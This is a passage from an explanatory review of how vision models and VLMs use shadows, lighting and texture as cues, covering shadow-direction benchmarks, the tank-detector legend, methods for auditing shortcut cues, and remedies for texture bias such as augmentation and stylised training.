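GPT-5 and Gemma 4 12B both seem to be somewhat sensitive to the direction of the shadow, although Morita and colleagues conclude that only Gemini does better than chance. When GPT-5 chose the same picture in both orders, it was right in about 79 pairs and wrong in about 41, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Gemma 4 12B was right in about 134 and wrong in about 79. But in most pairs, the order of the pictures determined each model's answer.

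When the open models had to choose between the correct picture and the one with no shadow, they picked the correct one 80% of the time on average. This may mean they are sensitive to missing shadows, but as Morita and colleagues point out, they could have done this just by preferring the picture with more detail.

Mirroring a picture changes the object as well as the shadow, including the object's shading and any lettering, and these extra clues may have helped the students. To test the shadow alone, the researchers rotated it and left the object unchanged. The open models then picked the correct picture 64.0% of the time, partly because a rotated shadow no longer matches the object's outline. The researchers had an image editor redraw these shadows in more natural shapes and kept only the 98 pictures without visible flaws. Accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to the 51.4% for mirrored pictures.

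ShadowBench can't show whether a VLM expects light from above, because it offers no upward direction as an answer and its scenes have shadows on the ground, cast by light from above. It also measures direction coarsely. When Morita and colleagues asked five VLMs to give the direction of a visible shadow as an hour on a clock face, the best was exactly right 31% of the time. The bump-or-dent questions from the experiments on people would be a better way to find the light direction a VLM assumes, because they need only a choice between two answers.

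### Letting an image generator draw the shadow

Image generators did much better on the missing shadows. In Morita and colleagues' procedure, the VLM writes an instruction for an image editor to add a shadow, without giving a direction. The editor draws the shadow, and the VLM reads its direction. With FLUX.1 Kontext, an open image editor, the average score of the 19 open VLMs rose from 35.6% to 58.9%. When the VLMs used FLUX's shadow to help choose between the correct and mirrored pictures, their average rose from 51.4% to 73.5%.

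The gain might have come from splitting the problem into two steps, regardless of the direction the editor chose. To check this, the researchers tested ten of the VLMs after inserting the object's real shadow themselves, pointing it in either a random direction or the true one. The VLMs' answers matched the true direction 30.7% of the time with the random shadow, which is about the rate expected from guessing, 67.9% with the true shadow, and 65.0% with FLUX's shadow. FLUX's shadows therefore contained nearly all the information about direction that these VLMs could read from a picture.

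Three people who had not been told the true direction also judged FLUX's pictures, and found that the shadow fell in the right direction in 85.9% of scenes. This was about as often as the students had inferred the direction correctly. When Gemma 4 31B read the shadows, FLUX scored 79.7%, and the other editors scored 79.0% (Gemini 3 Pro Image), 73.4% (gpt-image-2) and 61.0% (OmniGen2).

Morita and colleagues argue that generators learn how light and shadow fit together because their training requires them to produce realistic images, while VLMs can learn to write text about images without this knowledge. The comparison is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the generators and VLMs also differ in their training images, size and design. A researcher could isolate the effect of the training goal only by training networks that differ in that goal but are otherwise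 identical, on the same images.

The VLMs may also encode more about the light than their answers show. An editor outputs an image, but a VLM has to put the direction of the light into words, and its language model may lose the information along the way. Training a simple classifier on the image encoder's output, as Hemmat and colleagues did for hidden shapes, would show whether that output already contains the direction of the light.

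Morita and colleagues' scenes contain evidence about the light, such as other shadows and the shading on the object, and FLUX apparently uses it. Most of the generators' knowledge that they call a "shadow prior" is therefore not a prior. To find out what a generator assumes without such evidence, a tester could give it a picture of a plain grey peg sticking out of an evenly lit wall, ask it to add a shadow, and repeat this a hundred times. Unlike the ground in ShadowBench, a wall leaves room for a shadow above the peg as well as below it. If most of the shadows fell below the peg, the generator would be assuming light from above.

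## Auditing photographs in which light or texture goes with the label

A cautionary tale about light in photographs has circulated since at least the early 1990s. In a common version, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of them. It classified the other half perfectly, but when the Pentagon tested it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

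*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions of the story and concludes that it probably never happened. The versions contradict each other on almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, photographed on sunny days in some versions and cloudy days in others. The giveaway may be the sky, the angle of the shadows or a roll of film that came out too dark. No version leads back to a report of the experiment. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article that helped to spread it, but *Detecting Tanks* points out that Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book without calling it a legend.

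The tale has some basis in the early 1960s, when Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a network that recognised tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports. In an email quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembers hearing a talk about a tank-detecting network at about that time and telling the speaker that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone checked this. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that people turned Fredkin's objection into a finding as they retold it. If he was talking about Kanal and Randall's network, he may well have been wrong, because their group had already studied ways to remove absolute brightness from the photographs.

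The essay also argues that a modern CNN is unlikely to make this mistake. Developers usually standardise the brightness of their pictures, randomly brighten and darken them during training, and start from a network already trained on many kinds of photograph. These are good reasons to doubt that a CNN would rely on average brightness alone, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would use shadows or a background, especially if one team took all the photographs on a few days. The essay itself mentions classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright watermark, and cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57% on ImageNet's cars but 36% on those from another collection.

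### How to run an audit

An audit looks for such pairings in the photographs and then checks whether the model uses them. It has four steps:

1. Label each test photograph for its light, background, pose, surface texture and source.
2. Compare error rates between groups that combine a class with a condition, such as tanks in sunshine.
3. Try to predict the class from the light alone.
4. Change only the suspected factor in some photographs and see whether the model's answers change.

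Suppose someone really did build the tank detector and tested it on 2,000 photographs:

| | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 855 of 900 correct (95%) | 40 of 100 correct (40%) |
| No tank | 40 of 100 correct (40%) | 855 of 900 correct (95%) |

Overall accuracy is 1,790 / 2,000, or 89.5%. The mean over the four groups is only 67.5%, which is the accuracy to expect if tanks and empty forests were each photographed equally often in both kinds of weather. Accuracy is 89.5% for both kinds of weather and for both classes, so the problem appears only when the tester splits the photographs by class and weather together.

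The most informative groups are usually the smallest. An error rate of 40% has a 95% margin of about ±10 points with 100 photographs and about ±30 points with ten. A tester who finds few photographs of an unusual combination should take more before trusting its error rate.

In the third step, the tester reduces each photograph to a few numbers that describe its light, such as average brightness, colour cast and the contrast between lit and shaded areas. A simple classifier then predicts the class from these numbers. In the example, a rule that uses only the weather would be right 90% of the time, slightly more often than the detector. It's best to cover the object before measuring the light, because a swan makes a photograph brighter than a crow does in any weather. If the classifier scores well, a shortcut is available, but the model may not use it.

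Editing the photographs tests whether the model relies on the weather. If the weather causes the detector's errors, turning cloudy tank photographs into sunny ones should lower its accuracy from 95% to about 40%. If accuracy falls only to 90%, most of the errors have another cause, perhaps that the sunny tanks stood in a different forest. The tester should also run some photographs through the same editing program without changing the weather, since the program may leave traces that cause errors themselves.

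### What goes with errors in ImageNet

Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, carried out the first two steps on a large scale. Annotators labelled all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, and 12,000 of its training photographs. It is difficult to say what is unusual about a photograph seen in isolation, so the annotators compared each one with three typical photographs of the same class. They ticked every difference they saw from a list of 16, which included pose, background, texture, brighter light and darker light, and described the differences in words. The researchers used these descriptions to choose one main difference per photograph. They then calculated

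error ratio = error rate on photographs with the factor / error rate on all photographs

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy was wrong 2.02 to 2.11 times as often as its overall rate on photographs whose main difference was an unusual texture, a partly blocked object, or an unusual breed or type. For texture, that means it was wrong on about a third of the photographs. Most of the 2,200 models studied also made more errors on these kinds of photographs, whatever their design or training. Errors were comparatively few in unusually bright or dark light.

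Comparing each photograph with others of the same class makes the audit more sensitive. In the tank example, the label "sunny" has an error ratio of 1, because the detector is wrong on 10.5% of photographs in either weather. The label "brighter than typical for this class" would apply only to the 100 sunny tanks. The detector is wrong on 60% of those, so the ratio is 5.7.

Light may still cause errors despite its low ratios. Annotators recorded whether the light was brighter or darker, but not its direction or colour. A photograph that differs mainly in brightness is also likely to be typical in other ways, which makes it easier to classify. There are also exceptions to the averages. For clothing and home appliances, darkness was one of the three factors most often associated with the vision transformer's errors.

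The texture results also call for caution. The researchers chose as typical the photographs that a ResNet50 classified correctly with the most confidence. If ResNet50 relies on texture, those photographs will tend to have the usual texture for their class, and such networks will tend to misclassify photographs with unusual textures. Some of the errors may also be mistakes in ImageNet's labels, which were least accurate for the same factors that gave the best models trouble.

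A tester who looks for exceptions will also find some by chance. Idrissi and colleagues sorted ImageNet's classes into 17 broad groups. Testing 16 factors in each group takes 272 comparisons, and about 14 of them would pass the usual 5% significance threshold even if no factor had any effect.

### Taking photographs that break the pairing

Annotation can't help much when an unusual combination is missing from the collection. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, therefore paid workers to photograph household objects at home. An app randomly assigned each worker one of four rooms, an orientation for the object and a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees), so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. The collection has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

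On those 113 classes, six networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own photographs. One of them, ResNet-152, was right 29% of the time, while people scored about 95% in a preliminary test. Retraining ResNet-152's last layer on 16 of the new photographs per class raised its accuracy to 45%, and using 64 per class raised it to 50%.

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to room, rotation and viewpoint, which they randomised. For each class, they ranked the rooms, rotations and viewpoints from best to worst, then averaged over classes. The gap between best and worst was 15 points for rooms and viewpoints and 20 for rotations. But ranking the results first produces a gap even when the room makes no difference. A class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If the network were right 29% of the time in every room, chance alone would put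 the best room about 15 points ahead of the worst. A tester could avoid this by ranking the rooms on half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half.

The total drop is much too large to be chance, but we can't attribute all of it to pose and background. The workers used phones and whatever lamps they had, while ImageNet's photographs are mostly ones that people chose to share online. ObjectNet did not control the lighting and left that for a future version.

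### Rephotographing pictures under different lamps

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, printed 1,000 photographs from a reduced version of ImageNet and photographed each print under six controlled lighting conditions. For each condition they took five shots with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings, which gave 192,000 images. They built this collection, called ImageNet-ES Diverse, to test Lens, a program that tries several camera settings and keeps the image on which the classifier is most confident. The classifier was much more accurate with Lens than with automatic exposure.

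The advantage may depend on how they made the prints. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, reprinted 20 of the pictures at two sizes and photographed them with two amounts of zoom, under five strengths of light. These are the average accuracies of 12 classifiers:

| Prints | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best setting for each picture |
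|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection, same 20 pictures | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

Enlarging the print raised accuracy by 32 points. Lens lost its advantage in all four new versions, but twenty pictures are too few to tell whether it is slightly better or worse than automatic exposure. The new lamps also did not match the original ones, so the lighting may account for some of the difference from the original collection. The effect of print size is much clearer, because Yuan and colleagues compared the same pictures under the same lamps. Anyone who reports accuracy under difficult lighting should therefore also report how large the object appears in the image.

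Prints also cannot be used to test whether a classifier depends on the direction of light. A new lamp changes the brightness and colour of the whole print, but the shading on the photographed object stays the same, so a mug lit from the left in the original picture still looks lit from the left. That test requires real objects, or rendered ones as in a lighting sweep. Yuan and colleagues did photograph four real objects, all scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog), but four are enough only for a pilot.

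### Separating skin tone from light in photographs of faces

Programs that analyse faces can also learn from the way people take photographs. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 2017 news report about a program that guessed people's sexual orientation from their faces. Another researcher had noticed in his studies of dating profiles that gay people tended to post higher-quality photographs, which such a program could use as a cue. Michal Kosinski, who helped develop the program, replied that the team had gone to great lengths to rule out such influences.

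Skin tone is particularly hard to separate from light, because darker skin under a bright lamp can produce the same pixels as lighter skin under a dim one. The whites of the eyes can reveal the difference, since a dim lamp darkens them too. Automatic exposure may also leave a dark face too dim against a pale wall, and brightening the photograph afterwards doesn't bring back detail the camera failed to record.

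One way to separate the effects of light and skin tone is to photograph the same people under several lights with fixed camera settings. Any change in a person's result must then come from the light or from small changes in pose and expression. This doesn't isolate skin tone, because people with different skin tones also differ in other ways. Rendered faces can isolate it, because the tester can change the reflectance of the skin without changing the face or the lamps. Faces from an image generator are riskier. If darker skin went with dimmer light or a particular hairstyle in the generator's training photographs, asking for darker skin may also change the light or the hairstyle. The tester should have people check that only the skin has changed.

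Even with perfect measurements, two studies can disagree about how much of a gap comes from light. Take these invented error rates for a program that matches faces to identity photographs:

| | Well lit | Dimly lit |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 2% (80% of photographs) | 6% (20%) |
| Darker skin | 3% (40% of photographs) | 15% (60%) |

The overall error rate is 2.8% for people with lighter skin and 10.2% for people with darker skin, a gap of 7.4 points. If the photographs of darker-skinned people were as well lit as those of lighter-skinned people, their error rate would be 5.4% and the gap would be 2.6 points. Researchers who made this comparison would attribute 4.8 points of the gap to light. If the photographs of lighter-skinned people were instead as dim as those of darker-skinned people, their error rate would be 4.4% and the gap would be 5.8 points. Researchers who made this second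 comparison would attribute only 1.6 points to light.

Both calculations are correct. They differ because dim light adds 12 points of error for darker skin and only 4 for lighter skin, so part of the gap comes from the combination of dim light and darker skin. An audit should publish all four error rates and the share of photographs in each group. It should not excuse the part of the gap due to light, because someone unlocking a door in a dim corridor faces the 15% error rate whatever its cause.

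### Colour in medicine, texture from above

Before calling a cue a shortcut, an auditor has to know what a specialist would use. Burgert and colleagues applied their method of suppressing one cue at a time to ResNet50s trained on medical and satellite images as well as ordinary photographs. The collections have different numbers of classes, so they rescaled each result:

retained performance = (accuracy with the cue suppressed − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

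If a model chooses among eight classes, chance accuracy is 12.5%. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 50% leaves 37.5 / 77.5, or 48%, of the model's above-chance accuracy.

Local shape again mattered most in ordinary photographs. In most of the medical collections, removing colour greatly reduced performance, which makes sense for skin disease and stained tissue. Chest X-rays were an exception because they are already grey. Smoothing away texture did moderate harm with images of tissue and blood cells but little with images of skin and retinas. In the satellite collections, removing colour also reduced performance, and smoothing reduced it greatly in all five, probably because fields and housing estates are repeating patterns with no outline of their own.

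These results show which cues the networks use, but a legitimate cue can also be a shortcut. The colour of a tissue slide depends on both the disease and the stain. If one hospital supplies most of the cancer slides and stains them darker, colour is both a medical sign and a shortcut. Comparing error rates by hospital can help separate these uses, which removing colour can't do. Training such a network to prefer shape might make it use less of the colour information that a doctor needs.

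### Shortcuts in the slow changes of brightness

In images of fabric or tissue, a model should rely on fine texture, and the broad variation in brightness may be incidental. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* by splitting images into frequencies. They used a mathematical transform that rewrites each image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes across the whole picture to changes from one pixel to the next. The slowest pattern is flat and records the average brightness, which is the cue Fredkin suspected. The next few describe gradual changes, such as a shadow across one side.

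The researchers removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test images and trained a new network for each amount removed. They call low frequencies a shortcut if the network depends on them disproportionately and its accuracy on ordinary test images rises when they are removed. This definition is broader than the usual one because it can include rules that don't work well even on ordinary images.

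ResNet50s trained on tissue, fabric and ground surfaces met both conditions, with gains of up to 10%. On tissue, accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. The gains were far larger with artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies. Fog lowered the accuracy of the original networks by as much as 70%, and removing low frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. Blur, which alters high frequencies, had little effect on the original networks but sometimes did more harm to the new ones, because they relied on fine detail.

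For satellite images, by contrast, removing low frequencies lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by about 1%, though it improved accuracy on altered ones. A region's overall brightness evidently helps distinguish forest from water. This fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that satellite classifiers use colour as well as texture.

Şirin and colleagues also tested large pretrained models, leaving each one unchanged and training only a final layer on its output. On ground surfaces, DINOv2's accuracy rose slightly without low frequencies, the larger DINOv3's held steady at first, and CLIP's fell sharply. They conclude that CLIP is heavily biased towards low frequencies. But CLIP had never trained on images without low frequencies, whereas each ResNet50 had done so from the start, so CLIP's accuracy may have fallen partly because the images were unlike its training data.

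Low resolution made the dependence worse. For ground surfaces, the lowest frequency contributed 28% of accuracy in images 224 pixels wide and 47% in images 56 pixels wide. A developer who shrinks photographs to save computing time may therefore make a network more likely to use overall brightness.

Şirin and colleagues describe the low frequencies as background features such as shading and camera effects, but they did not label the photographs for light. Removing low frequencies might also help because it makes fine detail easier to learn. To check for a lighting shortcut, an auditor could train one classifier on the low frequencies alone and another on fine detail, then test both on the same fabrics under a new lamp. If the first classifier's accuracy fell sharply while the second's held up, the low frequencies would have been a lighting shortcut.

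## Finding the cause of a bias and checking a remedy

An audit can show that a model's errors vary with the lighting or texture in photographs, but not why the model learned to use that cue. The cause may be the training photographs or how the developer cropped or recoloured them. It may also be the network's design, the objective (the quantity that training improves) or the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network.

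To isolate a cause, a researcher trains networks that differ in only one of these factors. Han and colleagues did this by changing only the light in their training images. Each version needs several runs from different random starting values. If three runs of one version have shape biases of 20%, 22% and 24%, and three runs of another have 23%, 25% and 27%, the three-point difference between their averages is hardly larger than the variation within each version.

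### Whether CNNs find shape hard to learn

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) first tested whether CNNs have trouble learning shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shapes and textures, once to name the shape and once the texture. If the design of CNNs made shape hard to learn, the shape task should have needed more images or more training than the texture task.

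The clearest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ss. The shape (the large letter) and the texture (the small letters) come from the same alphabet, so neither is harder to tell apart in principle. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned it from fewer images and in less time. BagNet-17, which processes only patches 17 pixels wide, learned the small letters more easily.

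Ordinary CNNs can therefore learn shape when the labels require it. This experiment doesn't show which cue they use when shape and another cue both predict the label, as is usual in photographs.

### Cropping, blur and colour

Developers usually augment their training photographs, which means altering each one at random every time they feed it to the network. The standard method for ImageNet cuts out a region covering between 8% and 100% of the picture and enlarges it. A small crop from a photograph of a dog may contain only fur, so cropping often removes the outline and leaves the texture.

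Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained four CNNs with random crops and again with crops from the centre of each photograph:

| Model | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
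| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Centre crops raised every network's shape bias but lowered its accuracy. They show more of the object than random crops do, but they also give the network less variety. To separate these two effects, the researchers kept the crops random and raised their minimum size in steps from 8% to 64% of the picture. Shape bias rose with the minimum size, which supports the explanation that small crops reduce shape bias by hiding the object's outline.

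They also tried distorting the colours, blurring the photographs and adding noise, each in a random half of the training images. These are their results for ResNet-50:

| Changes to the training images | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Blur | 25.2% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
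| Noise | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Colour, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| The same, with crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| The same, applied to 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| The same, with training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The test images were not blurred or noisy, so the network itself had changed. Its answer also matched the shape more than three times as often as before. Its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

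The table also shows why a researcher should test each factor both alone and in combination. Noise raised shape bias by 11.2 points on its own, but by only 5.4 points when the training images already had blur and colour distortion. Its effect would have appeared about twice as large if the researchers had added it first.

### Objectives and the augmentation that comes with them

A change of training objective can come with other changes. SimCLR trains a network without labels by making its outputs similar for two altered versions of the same photograph. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels, which seems to show that labels encourage the use of texture.

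SimCLR trains without labels, but it also crops, blurs and recolours the photographs. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith used the same alterations with ordinary labels, shape bias reached 40.4%. The alterations therefore explain SimCLR's higher shape bias better than the missing labels do. Some training objectives also seem to affect shape bias. Training a network to predict how far a picture had been rotated gave a shape bias of 32.3%, while another method without labels gave 14.4%.

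### How reliable a cue is and how easy it is to learn

A network may prefer texture because texture reliably indicates the label or because it is easy to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate these explanations by defining two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, so a feature that indicates the right class in 90% of training examples has a predictivity of 0.9. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input.

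The researchers made artificial data in which they could independently set how predictive and how available each feature was. Each example was a list of 100 numbers containing two features. They could make a feature more available by amplifying it, or less available by passing it through extra transformations that the network would have to undo. They call the more predictive feature the core and the more available one the shortcut.

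Even an ideal classifier may make some use of the shortcut, because it carries information about the label. They therefore define

shortcut bias = the network's reliance on the shortcut − the ideal classifier's reliance on it

Reliance here measures how closely a classifier's decisions follow each feature, not how far its accuracy falls when a cue is removed. It runs from −1 for a classifier that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the ideal classifier's, so a network that scores 0.3 has a bias of 0.5 if the ideal classifier scores −0.2.

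When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. Adding layers increased the bias. Linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, had little bias, but one hidden layer of the usual nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

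A mathematical analysis gave a similar result for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The network depends more on the feature with the larger value of

availability × μ

where μ measures how far apart the feature puts the two classes. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, 0.7 to 0.52 and 0.6 to 0.25. Suppose the core has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut is four times as available. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.7 wins, since 4 × 0.52 = 2.1, while one with a predictivity of 0.6 loses, since 4 × 0.25 = 1.0. The proof relies on several approximations, so it is better evidence for the trade-off than for any exact threshold in a real image model.

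In images, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and a ResNet18 relied on the larger object even when its colour predicted the label less well. They then used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds shown against land or water backgrounds. The more often the background matched the bird in training, the more errors a ResNet18 made on birds against mismatched backgrounds, and the effect was much larger than for an ideal classifier. Shrinking the background, blanking parts of it or removing its colour improved accuracy on those birds.

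These definitions may explain why augmentation changes texture bias. Small crops make shape less predictive because they often cut off the outline. Blur and noise make texture less available. This explanation is plausible, but Hermann, Chen and Kornblith did not measure predictiveness and availability separately.

Measuring availability in an existing data set is also difficult. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rose when the shortcut coincided with the label more often, so the measure partly reflects predictivity. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns after another. Researchers can therefore separate predictivity from availability more reliably by controlling both when they make the images.

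### Planted shortcuts in CNNs and transformers

One way to get that control is to plant a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added cues to training images so that position and brightness correlated with the class. They trained CNNs, vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks that connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. CNNs with a low learning rate were less likely to rely entirely on the shortcut. Transformers made almost no use of the real content, especially when they had no positional encodings, the added numbers that mark each patch's place in the image.

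An earlier version of *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) describes one such shortcut, a white square of 4 × 4 pixels whose position depends on the image's class. The researchers added it to four datasets of small images showing digits, clothing and everyday objects. Accuracy was nearly perfect on test images with the square and much lower on images without it. The drop was largest for the transformers and smallest for the CNNs, and it grew with longer training.

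This ranking may not apply to other shortcuts. A square's position is harder for a CNN to use, for the same reason a CNN could not tell stars from moons by location. Transformers usually score higher than CNNs for shape on cue-conflict images, so a design vulnerable to a positional shortcut may still resist a texture shortcut. The small collections may also have disadvantaged the transformers, which tend to need more images to learn the real content.

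The effect of the learning rate depends on the cue. In Suhail and Sethi's experiments, a higher learning rate made networks depend more on the white square. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that a higher learning rate made ResNet-50s classify more by shape, and suggest that it adds randomness to training much as noise in the images does. These results can both be true, since a white square is neither the object's shape nor its texture, but they show that a lower learning rate does not always prevent shortcuts.

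### Architecture or training

Several results suggest that texture bias stems from architecture. In Kayyam's experiments, small CNNs relied on texture even though shape predicted the label equally well. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found a higher shape bias in AlexNet than in ResNet-50 for all three objectives they tried with both. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found that depth and nonlinear units increase shortcut bias. This may explain why networks take shortcuts, but not why a CNN would prefer texture more than a transformer does, since transformers are also deep and nonlinear.

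Augmentation raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% without changing the network's design, which is evidence that training affects the bias. Replacing all its convolutions with local attention, a mechanism similar to a transformer's, lowered shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%, no closer to people than ordinary CNNs.

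A remedy that works doesn't show what caused the bias. Glasses correct short sight, but a lack of glasses doesn't cause it. Augmentation could likewise compensate for a preference that comes from the network's design.

The preference for texture may also arise late in the network. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith froze trained networks and fitted simple classifiers to the output of their layers, using the original cue-conflict images. Classifiers fitted to AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6%. Those fitted to ResNet-50's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9%. Shape became harder to recover in later layers. The networks had evidently computed a good deal of information about shape that their final answers did not use.

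To separate architecture from training, a researcher could cross the two factors, training each design on each kind of image. Navon figures would suit this well. In one training set, both the large letter and the small letters would always indicate the class. In another, the small letters would always do so but the large letter only 80% of the time. The researcher would then test every network on figures whose large and small letters conflict. Here is an invented set of results, given as the share of answers that follow the large letter:

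| | Both cues equally reliable | Small letters more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 50% | 20% |
| Vision transformer | 70% | 40% |

Here the training images change the result by 30 points and the architecture changes it by 20, so both matter. Each row would contain the same number twice if architecture were the only cause, and the two rows would be identical if the images were the only cause. If only the CNN responded to the change in images, it would make little sense to ask which factor is the root cause.

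The experiment must use the same pictures for both designs. Enlarging the letters separately for each network until both cues are equally easy for it would remove the difference that the experiment is meant to find. But the learning rate needs tuning for each design, because a rate that suits a CNN may leave a transformer poorly trained.

### Training on repainted photographs

The best-known remedy appeared in the 2019 conference version of the research that identified texture bias. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to repaint ImageNet's photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. Each picture keeps its label and most of its outline, but its texture now comes from a painting unrelated to the label. Because texture no longer predicts the label, a network trained on these images has to learn other features.

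Gavrikov and Keuper, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, measured a shape bias of 0.81 for a ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred pictures and 0.21 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Part of this gain may come from the resemblance between the cue-conflict test images and the training pictures, since style transfer produced both, as Kihara and colleagues point out.

In their own comparison, a ResNet-34 trained on both ordinary and stylised (repainted) photographs was 7.1 percentage points more accurate on sketches than one trained only on ordinary photographs. They then froze each network and trained only a new final layer on 19 other image datasets. The network with stylised training did worse on 12 of them, so what it had learned about outlines was useful for sketches but did not make its features better in general.

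### Learning from edges

The event-camera method of Kihara and colleagues leaves the photographs as they are and changes what the network has to match. It is a form of distillation, in which a "student" network learns partly from the probabilities that a "teacher" network gives. The teacher had learned from recordings of ImageNet photographs displayed on a monitor, which contain mostly edges. In effect, the student's training minimised

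0.8 × error on the correct label + 1.8 × mismatch with the teacher

The teacher's accuracy was 48%, and a student trained only on its answers reached 53.5% on ordinary photographs. Adding the correct labels brought the student within about four points of an ordinary ResNet-34. Shape bias rose from 0.212 to 0.375, but the student still chose texture more often than shape.

To find out whether event cameras were necessary, the researchers compared the student with networks trained in other ways. The table gives changes from the ordinary network in percentage points, and positive numbers are improvements. "New tasks" is the average over the 19 other collections.

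| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Altered hues | Sketches | Fine-grained noise | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event recordings | 69.7% | +3.6 | +4.4 | +17.4 | +1.6 |
| Drawings from an edge detector | 71.1% | +4.3 | +4.2 | −5.9 | +0.2 |
| Simulated events | 71.8% | −3.4 | −3.2 | +18.9 | −5.4 |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | −11.2 | −2.4 | +28.1 | −1.8 |
| Noisy photographs | 74.4% | +0.8 | +1.7 | +13.4 | −0.8 |
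| Stylised and ordinary photographs | 72.2% | +0.5 | +7.1 | +19.3 | −0.9 |

Only the event recordings improved all four results, though another method did better on each of the first three. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers chose altered hues, shapes and fine-grained noise as criteria after finding that their student model did well with them.

When both networks received a longer, more modern form of training, the student's advantage fell from 4.4 to 2.0 points on sketches and from 3.6 to 1.8 on altered hues, while its ImageNet accuracy was 5.1 points below the ordinary network's. The student also did worse than the ordinary network under heavy pixelation, which breaks up edges. Recording from a monitor doesn't test how well the camera handles very bright and very dark scenes, so these results don't show whether the method helps when the lighting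 changes.

### Steering a VLM by its prompt

A developer who can't retrain a VLM can still change the prompt. Asking for the shape or the texture doesn't alter the model's weights, but it can change which of the available cues the language model's answer reflects.

Gavrikov and colleagues partly shifted the models' bias by prompting, without significantly affecting accuracy. Asking for texture had a larger effect than asking for shape, because the answers to neutral questions already resembled those to questions about shape. Synonyms also worked, though less consistently for texture, since words such as "feeling" and "touch" have other meanings. For two VLMs, LLaVA-NeXT 7B and InternVL-Chat 1.1, prompts produced by an automatic search increased texture bias more than hand-written prompts did, but increased shape bias by about the same amount.

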